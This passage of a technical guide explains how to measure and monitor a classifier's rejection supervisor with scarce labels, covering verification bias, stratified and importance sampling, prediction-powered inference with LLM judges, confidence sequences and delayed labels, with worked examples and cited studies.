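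1. **Collect labelled shifts.** Useful sources are other hospitals or cameras, later time periods, and artificially corrupted inputs. Old production data is best if its labels have since arrived. A bank can go back to last January, calculate the estimate it would have made then, and compare it with the fraud that customers later reported.
2. **Fix everything in advance.** The model, the supervisor's threshold and any calibration should come from nominal data only. If a method needs an example of a shift, as that of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues does, the operator should set it up on one type and test it on others.
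3. **Estimate the quantity that matters.** To judge a supervisor, this means recall, precision or supervised accuracy, not just the model's error rate. In the earlier example with meaningless scores, the estimated error rate was exactly right and the estimated recall was 70% instead of 13%. Batches should be as small as the ones in production.
4. **Break the assumption on purpose.** For POT, the operator could remove most of the ships from a batch. For a calibrated score, they could add inputs of a class that the model has never seen.
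5. **Group the results by severity.** Suppose a method is off by 1 point on 90 mild shifts and by 25 points on 10 severe ones. The plain average is 3.4 points, which looks acceptable. Averaging the two groups equally, as Zang and colleagues do, gives 13.
6. **Compare with doing nothing.** The simplest estimate is that the test results still hold. A method that can't beat it on the labelled shifts isn't worth running.

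The direction of the mistakes matters as well as their size, because overestimating the error rate leads to an unnecessary check, while underestimating it leaves the errors in place. The operator should therefore record the largest underestimate in the back-test and assume that a larger one is possible, since production may bring a shift that the back-test didn't include. If the largest underestimate was 6 percentage points and the production estimate is 5%, the true error rate could be 11% or higher. If the system can't tolerate 11%, the operator needs labels.

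## Spending a small labelling budget

### Labels from rejected cases only

The most common mistake in measuring a supervisor is to use only the labels that reviewers produce when they handle rejected predictions. In the 10,000-input example, those labels are enough to calculate precision and apply the cost rule, but they include none of the 150 missed errors. Recall calculated from them would be 350 / 350 = 100%, as it would be for any supervisor that caught at least one error.

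Some accepted predictions usually get labelled without any planned labelling, for example when a customer complains. Adding these labels hardly improves the recall estimate. If the supervisor catches 350 errors and misses 150, and complaints reveal 10 of the missed errors, recall appears to be 350 / 360 = 97%, though it is really 350 / 500 = 70%.

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which provides the label, only to men whose blood test is above a cut-off, so they learn little about cancer in the others. Cronin and Vickers work through a made-up scan of 500 patients:

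| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan's sensitivity across all patients is about 57%.

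Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

Scaling up works only if the checked patients in each row are typical of that row. This is doubtful in medicine, because doctors rarely biopsy someone with a normal scan unless something else worries them. The operator of a supervisor, however, can usually pick accepted cases at random, because reading them harms nobody.

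### Sampling accepted cases

With a random sample of accepted cases, the operator can estimate recall:

missed errors ≈ accepted cases × share of the sample that is wrong

recall ≈ caught errors / (caught errors + missed errors)

Suppose a reviewer labels a random sample of 300 of the 8,700 accepted cases and finds no errors. The other 8,400 may still contain some. If 1% of accepted predictions were wrong, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%, or 87 hidden errors. With 350 caught errors, that limit implies a recall of at least 350 / 437, or about 80%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit after finding no errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels.

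A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 137 hidden errors, and the operator can then claim only that recall is at least 72%.

In the example, 1.7% of accepted predictions are wrong, so a sample of 300 of them should contain about five errors. Finding five gives an estimate of 145 missed errors in total and a recall of 71%, very close to the true value. But the two-sided 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.54% to 3.85%, which corresponds to between 47 and 335 missed errors and a recall between 51% and 88%. Halving the width of the recall range takes about four times as many labels. With 21 errors in 1,200 cases, the range would be about 60% to 79%.

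Estimates based on so few errors can change a lot when one more is found. In the scan example, finding two cancers instead of one among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would lower the corrected sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers had found no missed cases among the women they checked, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. Reports of recall should therefore include the number of missed errors in the sample.

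AUROC estimates have the same problem. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the true AUROC was 0.75 and doctors checked 10% of the participants, mostly those with high test results. After correction for verification bias, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study that checked all of its 100 participants would have been about as precise.

The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate, because it depends on correct predictions, which are plentiful. The rate is 9.9% if the supervisor missed 47 errors and 10.2% if it missed 335.

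Some fallbacks, such as stopping a car, produce no labels, so the operator has to sample rejected cases as well. A small sample may be enough for the cost rule. If the model was wrong on 27 of 100 randomly sampled rejections, precision is between about 19% and 37%. If an error costs $50 and a review costs $2, the supervisor needs a precision of only 4% to beat the model alone, so those 100 labels are enough to show that it does.

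The sample also has to come from the conditions the operator wants to know about. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier of clothing photographs that would also have to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Given the paper's assumed limit on how far the two kinds of image could differ, labelling only upright images could not reach the required precision, however many were labelled, but labelling some of each kind could.

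### Stratified and importance sampling

With random sampling, most labels only confirm that correct predictions are correct, about 295 out of 300 in the example. Two standard methods get more information from each label.

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the cases into groups, called strata, that probably have different error rates, such as day and night images. The operator samples each stratum separately, then averages the results, weighted by stratum size. This prevents the estimate from being skewed by drawing too many night images by chance. In importance sampling, the operator samples suspicious cases more often, then gives each one less weight in the estimate to compensate.

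Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two:

1. Divide the cases into strata.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labelling budget in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw cases with probabilities that rise with a score, such as the model's uncertainty.
4. Label the drawn cases and calculate the weighted error rate.

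The estimator is:

error rate ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σ z × (p / q)

Here wⱼ is the share of all cases in stratum j, and nⱼ is the number of labels allocated to it. For each drawn case, z is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, q is the chance of picking that case in one draw, and p is the chance if every case in the stratum were equally likely.

Suppose 5,800 of the 8,700 accepted images were taken during the day and 2,900 at night. A budget of 300 labels, split proportionally, gives 200 to day and 100 to night. Within each stratum, the operator makes each of the most uncertain 20% of images four times as likely to be picked as each of the others, so half of the draws come from that 20%. An error there has a weight p / q of 0.4, and an error anywhere else has a weight of 1.6.

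| | Labels | Errors in the most uncertain fifth | Other errors | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 200 | 5 | 0 | 5 × 0.4 / 200 = 1.0% |
| Night | 100 | 4 | 1 | (4 × 0.4 + 1.6) / 100 = 3.2% |

The overall estimate is ⅔ × 1.0% + ⅓ × 3.2% = 1.73%, or about 151 missed errors. The sample contained ten errors, about twice as many as a random sample would. Without the weights, the operator would have calculated 10 / 300 = 3.3%, nearly double the weighted estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the single night-time error outside the most uncertain fifth, which accounts for 46 of the 151.

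Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested these methods on six labelled datasets by hiding the labels and repeatedly drawing samples. The table shows each method's relative efficiency, the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels for the same accuracy.

| Data | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
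|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| | | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.78% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| | | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| | | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

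The combined method beat random sampling every time, and it gained most on the two datasets with the rarest errors. Importance sampling alone beat the combined method in three rows, but only the difference on Digits is larger than the noise. Even that difference is uncertain, because the appendix gives 1.65 for importance sampling there instead of 3.44. The combined method's advantage on MNIST is also within the noise. Its main benefit seems to be protection against a poor score, as with the breast tumours, where importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random.

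An operator will probably see smaller gains than these. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used different strata for each dataset, and on Digits they also changed how strongly the score affected the sampling when the budget went from 40 to 80 labels. An operator has to choose both settings before seeing any labels.

### The trouble with sampling by the supervisor's own score

A bigger reason for caution is that those experiments estimated the error rate over all inputs, including those a supervisor would reject. The errors among accepted inputs are the ones the supervisor's score missed, so sampling by the same score directs labels away from the most confident of those errors.

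The day and night design needs about 36% fewer labels than random sampling if 80% of the missed errors are in the most uncertain fifth of accepted inputs, but about 36% more if they are spread evenly. The two methods need the same number of labels when half of the missed errors are in that fifth, and the operator can't know the actual share beforehand.

Favouring uncertain cases more strongly is riskier. Suppose the operator picks cases in exact proportion to their uncertainty score, which averages 0.05. A confident error with a score of 0.001 has one fiftieth of the average chance of selection, so the sample will probably miss it and the estimated error rate will be too low. If the sample does include it, it counts as 50 errors, which adds about 17 percentage points to the estimate in a sample of 300. A case with a score of zero can never be selected, and weighting cannot correct for that.

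Every case therefore needs a chance of selection above zero, and preferably well above it. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) ensure this in *Pro-Active Inference* by mixing uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling. If half of the draws are uniform, no error can count as more than two errors. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) also need a minimum chance of selection in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* to prove that their confidence intervals are valid, and they warn that a model's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable.

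Another option is to choose cases by a signal the supervisor doesn't use, such as disagreement with a different model. However, Wu and colleagues found across eight datasets that adapting the sample as labels arrived could be more or less efficient than simpler methods, including uniform sampling. For a first measurement with a few hundred labels, a plain random sample of accepted cases is probably best, since its result doesn't depend on any score.

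### Prediction-powered inference

A proxy label is a cheap substitute for a label, such as the verdict of a language model that reads the input and the prediction. An operator could have a language model judge all 8,700 accepted cases in an afternoon. The share it marks as wrong isn't a reliable error rate, since automatic checks make mistakes of their own, sometimes the same ones as the supervisor. Prediction-powered inference uses proxy labels for every case and then corrects the result with a small random sample of true labels:

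estimate = proxy error rate on all cases + (true error rate − proxy error rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the proxy marks 3.0% of all accepted cases as wrong. In a random sample of 300, it marks 10 cases (3.33%), while people mark 6 (2.0%). The proxy is therefore 1.33 percentage points too high on the sample, and the corrected estimate is 3.0% − 1.33% = 1.67%. This means 145 missed errors and a recall of 71%.

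The correction works for any proxy, however biased, because the sample measures the bias directly. A poor proxy makes the interval wider but doesn't shift the estimate to one side. This requires a random sample and enough labels for the usual formulas to hold.

The interval can be wider than the one from the 300 labels alone. Suppose the proxy caught five of the six errors in the sample and also marked five correct predictions as wrong. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate for N cases with proxy labels and n with true labels:

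variance = (variance of the proxy) / N + (variance of true label − proxy) / n

The second term usually dominates, and here it depends on the six cases where people and the proxy disagree. With the human labels alone, the uncertainty would depend on the six errors. Six disagreements are about as noisy as six errors, so the proxy does not help and makes the estimate slightly less precise.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the proxy's contribution by a factor λ:

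estimate = true error rate on the sample + λ × (proxy error rate on all cases − proxy error rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the proxy. The best λ depends on how closely the proxy follows the true labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 2.0% − 0.48 × 0.33% = 1.84%, or 160 missed errors. If the sample reflects the proxy's quality accurately, the 300 labels are as informative as about 490 labels would be without the proxy.

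That "if" matters a lot when the sample contains only six errors. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) recommends at least 50 labels per stratum for the standard intervals, and resampling methods when there are fewer. But in the example, 50 accepted cases would contain less than one error on average, so meeting that minimum isn't enough. If people and the proxy agreed on every case in the sample, the formula would treat the correction as certain and return an interval that is far too narrow. The simple upper limit for a sample without errors avoids this problem.

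### When a proxy saves labels

Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for PPI++ when proxy labels are plentiful. The share of labels saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the proxy and the true labels. They also show how to calculate R² for a yes-or-no proxy from the error rate, the share of errors it catches and the share of correct predictions it wrongly marks. Applying their formulas to two imaginary judges shows why rare errors are difficult:

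| Judge | Labels saved if 50% of predictions are wrong | Labels saved if 1.7% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly marks 10% of correct predictions | 64% | 11% |
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly marks 1% of correct predictions | 80% | 54% |

The weaker judge would be very useful for a model that is wrong half the time, but it is nearly useless on accepted predictions, where the correct predictions it flags as wrong outnumber the errors it finds by more than six to one. Published label savings often come from balanced data. Merad and colleagues tested a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 568 conversations in which an AI assistant might have created a security risk. Experts had marked 52.5% of them as risky, and the judge marked 65.5%. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', and combining them with 100 expert labels was as useful as having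 143 to 157 expert labels without the judge. An operator shouldn't expect the same savings on accepted predictions, because fewer than 2% of them are wrong.

Some judges are too weak even for balanced data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the older model GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two answers was better. If both answers were equally likely to win, this would be an R² of about 0.13. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using at an R² of 0.4 or above and too poor below 0.2. Arawjo's software also needs at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

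More proxy labels can't make up for a weak judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews are needed with a judge to match the precision of 100 reviews without one. With an R² of 0.1, doubling the number of judged cases from 200 to 400 lowers the number of reviews from 95 to 92. With an R² of 0.8, it falls from 33 to 25. However many cases the judge handles, the number of reviews never falls below 100 × (1 − R²), which is 90 for the weak judge and 20 for the strong one.

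Reviewing more cases where the judge is unreliable also saves labels, but the gain is modest. In Kim's calculations, the gain was up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

A judge's scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In the example, a judge that called every accepted prediction correct would agree with perfect human labels 98.3% of the time but would never find an error. Uncorrected scores can also mislead researchers who use them to compare systems. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

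Using the judge's accuracy on rejected predictions to correct its verdicts on accepted ones can underestimate the error rate, because the judge may miss more of the confident errors. Operators with human review could make this correction without labelling any accepted predictions, since they already have labels for the 1,300 rejected ones. Suppose the judge detects 90% of the errors among rejected predictions and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. If it flags 3.0% of accepted predictions, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an error rate of 2.2%. If it detects only half of the errors among accepted predictions, the true rate is 4.1%.

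Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of such reuse going badly wrong. A language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality by adding the share of correct answers it accepted to the share of wrong answers it rejected and subtracting 1, so that 0 means no better than chance. The judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models' biology answers, a comparison put the wrong model ahead, with high apparent confidence. Accepted and rejected predictions from one model may differ less than these two models' answers did, but checking this requires labels for accepted predictions.

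The labelled sample also has to be new to the judge. If the operator adjusts the judge's instructions until they work well on the 300 labelled cases, the judge will make fewer errors on them than on new cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the intervals too narrow. Adding more judges may not help much, because different language models often make the same mistakes (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026).

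Operators who have several classifiers for the same task can instead use the method in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025). The study used 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones to fit a statistical model of how the classifiers' scores vary with the correct answer. The model then gives probable answers for the unlabelled cases, from which the operator can calculate any metric, including AUROC. Its estimates had about a fifth of the error of those from the labelled cases alone. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method has no separate step to correct a badly fitting model. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, and it could overlook errors that all the classifiers make with confidence.

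### Which labels support which metric

| Labels available | Metrics they support |
|---|---|
| None | Acceptance rate |
| Every rejected case, or a random sample of them | Precision, and whether the supervisor beats the model alone |
| Random sample of accepted cases | Supervised accuracy and the number of missed errors |
| Random samples of both groups | Recall, false alarm rate, the model's error rate and, with enough errors, AUROC |
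| Samples with known but unequal chances of selection | The same metrics, after weighting |
| Proxy labels for every case and true labels for random samples of both groups | The same metrics, with narrower intervals if the proxy is good |
| Complaints and chance discoveries | A minimum for the number of missed errors |

All the intervals in this section are for a single measurement. An operator who repeats the measurement every week and reacts to the worst result needs different intervals.

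### When the labels are wrong or disputed

The estimates so far rely on correct human labels. The fallible reviewer from the cost example overlooks 20% of wrong predictions and overturns 2% of correct ones. If this reviewer labelled everything, they would mark 299 rejected predictions as wrong (280 real errors and 19 correct predictions) and 291 accepted ones (120 real errors and 171 correct predictions). Recall would appear to be 299 / 590 = 51% instead of 70%. Most of this drop comes from the overturned predictions, because even a 2% error rate affects many predictions when so many are correct.

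Fixing this takes little extra labelling. In a sample of 300 accepted cases, the reviewer would mark about ten as wrong, and a second person can check those ten carefully. The same check on rejected cases would remove the 19 mistakes there. Errors that the reviewer overlooked would remain hidden, but if the reviewer overlooks the same share in both groups, the recall estimate is still correct, at 280 / 400 = 70%.

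However, reviewers who know that the supervisor rejected a case will probably look harder for a mistake. A similar problem in medicine, called differential verification, occurs when some patients get a different reference test from the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. The operator can avoid this bias in reviewing by mixing accepted and rejected cases in one queue and hiding the supervisor's decision and score from the reviewers.

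Careful people sometimes disagree because the input has no single right answer. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct, even for a perfectly trained expert. They found only 18 images that might qualify among the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain predictions, so standard test sets reveal little about how a supervisor handles such inputs. They also generated ambiguous images and tested 16 supervisors. Those best at detecting ambiguity were worse at detecting invalid, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated images, and vice versa.

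Forcing reviewers to choose one answer for an ambiguous input makes the labels noisy. If a digit could equally well be a 1 or a 4 and the model predicts 1, the reviewer's choice decides whether the prediction counts as an error. Rejecting the input is sensible either way, but half the time the reviewer would choose 1 and the operator would record a false alarm. There is no complete statistical solution yet. Merad and colleagues list disagreement among annotators as an open problem for their software, because the true labels are then uncertain too.

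The team can let reviewers answer "more than one right answer" and calculate recall twice, once counting these ambiguous cases as errors and once not. Suppose two of the five errors in the sample of accepted cases and 100 of the 350 caught errors are ambiguous. Recall is 71% with the ambiguous cases and 250 / (250 + 87) = 74% without them. This gap is small compared with the sampling error. If it were large enough to change the decision about the supervisor, the team would need to agree on what counts as an error before paying for more labels.

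## Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

After the first measurement, the operator has to keep checking the supervisor, because the inputs and the errors can change at any time. Repeated checks can produce false alerts, which signal a change when nothing has changed and are separate from the supervisor's own false alarms. For example, the operator could label a new random sample every month, calculate a 95% interval for the share of missed errors, and investigate whenever the interval excludes the old value. If nothing has changed, each check still has a 5% chance of a false alert, so the chance of at least one over 24 independent monthly checks is 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.

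Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 36 monthly checks on a loan model whose quality never changed. About 95% of the intervals for any given month contained the true value, but all 36 did in only 14% to 18% of the simulated histories.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among the planned checks. With it, all 36 intervals in Xu's simulation contained the true value in about 95% of histories, but they were 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as the uncorrected ones. The operator also has to choose the number of checks in advance, and if each interval uses only one month's labels, evidence of a small but lasting decline never accumulates.

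### Intervals that hold at every check

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, that are all correct together with a chosen probability:

P(the interval at time t contains the true value, for every t) ≥ 95%

An ordinary 95% interval provides this guarantee only at one sample size, chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the operator can check the results after each label and stop at any time.

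Confidence sequences, which remain valid under repeated checking, are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed sequences that stayed less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals even as the sample grew 100,000-fold. Making up a twofold difference in width would still take about four times as many labels, which is a lot when few are available.

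The choice of confidence sequence matters a lot when errors are rare. One simple formula from Howard and colleagues, applied to right-or-wrong outcomes, gives a margin of ±6.5 percentage points after 1,000 labels, whatever the error rate. That margin is too wide to be useful for the 1.7% error rate among accepted predictions in the 10,000-input example, where an ordinary interval would have a margin of about ±0.8 points. Howard and colleagues also derived sequences that become narrower when the outcomes vary little, as they do when nearly every prediction is correct, and an operator should use one of these.

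Operators who know when they will stop checking can use somewhat narrower intervals than a confidence sequence gives. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals that hold from a first check at m labels until a planned end at Δ × m labels. With Δ = 1 this is an ordinary interval, and with no planned end it is a confidence sequence. If the operator labels the same number of cases each month and checks from month 1 to month 24, the simplest version is about 50% wider than an ordinary interval at each check. It relies on a large-sample approximation, so the cases labeled by the first check must include a reasonable number of errors.

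### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used confidence sequences to watch a deployed model. They wanted alerts only for shifts that make the model noticeably worse, and they wanted to check continuously without more false alerts. Their method uses labelled cases alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added proxy labels through prediction-powered inference. The procedure is as follows:

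1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. From nominal data, estimate the nominal risk R₀, which is the average loss in normal conditions. Calculate an upper bound U₀ that is too low with probability at most δ₁.
3. In each period, label a few random inputs, get proxy labels for many others, and combine them into an estimate of that period's risk.
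4. Average these estimates from the first period to the present. This gives an estimate of the running risk, the average risk so far.
5. Use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ₂.
6. Raise an alert when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the tolerance, the extra risk that the operator is willing to accept.

If the true running risk never exceeds R₀ + ε, an alert can only happen if U₀ was too low or Lₜ was too high at some point. The probability of ever raising a false alert is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the operator keeps checking. This holds for any proxy and any type of shift, including real concept drift, because people label some inputs in every period.

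The operator can change the proxy's weight from period to period, as long as each weight is based only on earlier periods, because tuning it on the current labels could bias the estimate. Proxies also have a drawback here that they don't have in a single measurement. Combining proxy and true labels can push one period's estimate below 0 or above 1, and the bound has to allow for this wider range, so a weak proxy with a fixed weight can delay an alert. When Zhang and colleagues let the weight adapt, a weak proxy did about as well as labels alone.

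Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step, with a total error budget (δ₁ + δ₂) of 25%. In the first, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, which were small photographs. The running risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alert at about step 760, and the method that used only labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alert. With a different loss and the classifier's own predictions as the proxy, prediction-powered monitoring raised an alert at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 790.

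In the second experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and harder ones began to arrive at step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alerts came at about step 500 with the proxy and 530 without it. With the adaptive weight, better judges led to earlier alerts, which came on average at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and step 450 with the strongest.

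In the third task, from telecommunications, a base station decodes radio signals from a phone. The phone sends some symbols that the station already knows, and these serve as labels without extra labeling work. With the proxy, the alert again came earlier on average, this time without an additional model.

The proxy shortened the delay after the limit was passed by only about a fifth for the photographs and an eighth for the questions. The error budget of 25% is generous, and with a budget of 5% all these alerts would come later.

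### Pointing the check at the supervisor

The models in these experiments had no supervisors. To monitor a supervised system, the operator can define the loss as 1 if a prediction is wrong and the supervisor accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the share of all inputs that produce a missed error, which is 1.5% in the 10,000-input example. This is the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues at a fixed threshold.

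With this loss, rejected inputs need no labels, because their loss is 0 whatever the correct answer is. In a random sample of 300 inputs, the supervisor would reject about 39, so people would have to label only about 261. The sample has to be random within each period, not made up of complaints or convenient cases.

A supervisor that rejected everything would have zero risk, so the operator should also watch the rejection rate. If people review the rejected predictions, a second check can use a loss of 1 for each correct prediction that the supervisor rejects, with a nominal risk of 9.5%. The two checks should split the error budget, for example 2.5% each.

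### A late, sudden failure

The running risk is an average since the start, so a long good record hides a recent failure. Suppose the missed-error rate is 1.5% for 12 months and then jumps to 4.5%, and the alert limit U₀ + ε is 2.5%. After six bad months, the running risk is (12 × 1.5% + 6 × 4.5%) / 18 = 2.5%, which just reaches the limit. After 24 good months, it would take 12 bad months to reach the limit.

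An alert takes longer still, because the lower bound has to pass the limit too. Merad and colleagues give a formula for such a bound in their paper on GLIDE, their software for prediction-powered inference. The formula uses the large-sample confidence sequences from *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021). With 300 labels a month, no proxy and a 5% error budget, a check with this formula raises an alert about 13 months after the jump. If the operator had started the check on the day of the jump, the alert would have taken about three months.

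Merad and colleagues acknowledge that an average taken from a fixed start responds slowly to recent changes, and they suggest averaging over a trailing window instead. Their bound only covers the average from a fixed start, so a trailing window needs its own bound.

Another solution is to test for a change directly. Xu starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alert when no single value lies inside all of them. This guarantee is weaker than that of prediction-powered monitoring, which has only a small chance of ever raising a false alert. With 95% sequences and no change, Xu's method takes at least 20 months on average to raise one. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, also treat harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and show that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows. For a supervisor that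 guards against sudden failures, a faster alert is probably worth an occasional unnecessary investigation.

### The GLIDE simulation

Merad and colleagues compared valid repeated checks with the naive kind in simulated streams of 50 batches. Each batch had 500 cases, 50 of them with human labels and the rest with proxy labels only. They ran 250 simulations of a stable stream and 250 of a stream in which the risk suddenly rose, and tested three methods:

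- The naive method calculated a new prediction-powered interval for each batch.
- A confidence sequence used only the human labels.
- A second confidence sequence used the human and proxy labels.

On the stable stream, each method's error rate was how often its lower bound had ever risen above the true risk. The naive method exceeded its error budget before the 50 batches were over, but both confidence sequences stayed within theirs throughout. When the risk rose, the sequence with proxy labels detected the change more often and sooner than the one without them.

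This count is stricter than a count of false alerts because the alert threshold was above the true risk, so a bound could be wrong without causing an alert. An operator with a wide tolerance would therefore see fewer false alerts from the naive method than the simulation's count, though the number would still grow with every check.

Fifty labels per batch were enough in this simulation, but they are too few when missed errors are as rare as in the 10,000-input example. An operator with so few labels could combine several weeks into one period or use a bound that doesn't rely on large samples, as Zhang and colleagues did.

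### When the labels arrive late

All these methods assume that the labels for a period are available when the operator checks it. Suppose the operator learns of errors through customer reports, with 60% reported within 30 days, 90% within 60 and nearly all within 90. If a month has 10,000 inputs and 150 missed errors, the operator will know about only 90 of them after 30 days. Counting every unreported case as correct makes the missed-error rate appear to be 0.9% instead of 1.5%, so the latest month looks better than earlier ones even when the true rate hasn't changed.

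The safe procedure is to group cases by prediction date rather than label date, and to judge a month only once 90 days have passed since its last prediction. At the start of December, the latest month the operator can judge is August. The guarantee against false alerts still holds, but any alert comes at least three months late.

The operator could estimate the total number of errors earlier by scaling up the reports received so far. If customers usually report 60% of errors within 30 days, 90 reports by then imply 90 / 0.6 = 150 errors in total. Solozobov warns that this assumes a stable reporting pattern. If a new phone app leads customers to report 80% of errors within 30 days, the operator will see 120 reports and estimate 200 errors, although the true total is still 150. Early labels may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to confirm the most noticeable frauds first. Human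 review adds another imbalance, because reviewers immediately label the predictions that the supervisor rejects, while labels for accepted predictions arrive later.

If a person can determine the correct answer right away, the best remedy is to pay for prompt labels on a small random sample. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for cases where nobody can and labels arrive only occasionally. A second model predicts a range of plausible losses for each unlabelled input, and the test adjusts the width of these ranges as labels arrive. It then uses the value in each range that gives the least evidence of a problem, with a further allowance for ranges that miss the true loss.

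In an experiment on classifying forest cover, this check detected a growing share of difficult inputs much faster than a check that used only the labelled cases. It still depends on the labelled cases being representative of the others. Zhang and colleagues also tried an intermittent version of their method, but it uses a label-free bound between labels, which requires assumptions that the original method avoids.

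Solozobov proposes keeping score of how much the available evidence is worth while labels are missing. The evidence sufficiency score combines four quantities between 0 and 1:

S = A × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

Completeness is the share of decisions with confirmed labels. Freshness halves about every 35 days after the typical date of the latest labelled decisions. Reliability is the model's measured performance, and representativeness is the similarity between current and earlier inputs. The factor A lowers the whole score when completeness or reliability falls below a minimum, so good values for the other components can't compensate. A score below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

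In a simulation of a fraud model without new labels, the score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days even though nothing had changed. After 60 days it was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 with concept drift. The timing depends on weights and decay rates that Solozobov chose by judgement, and on a deliberately simple model that started close to the limit.

Solozobov also tested whether signals that need no labels could reveal the loss of evidence, using 590,540 online transactions over 182 days. The signals covered the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty. They detected added noise in the inputs in all five monthly windows, and noise combined with changed labels in another five out of five. They detected nothing in any of the five when only the labels changed.

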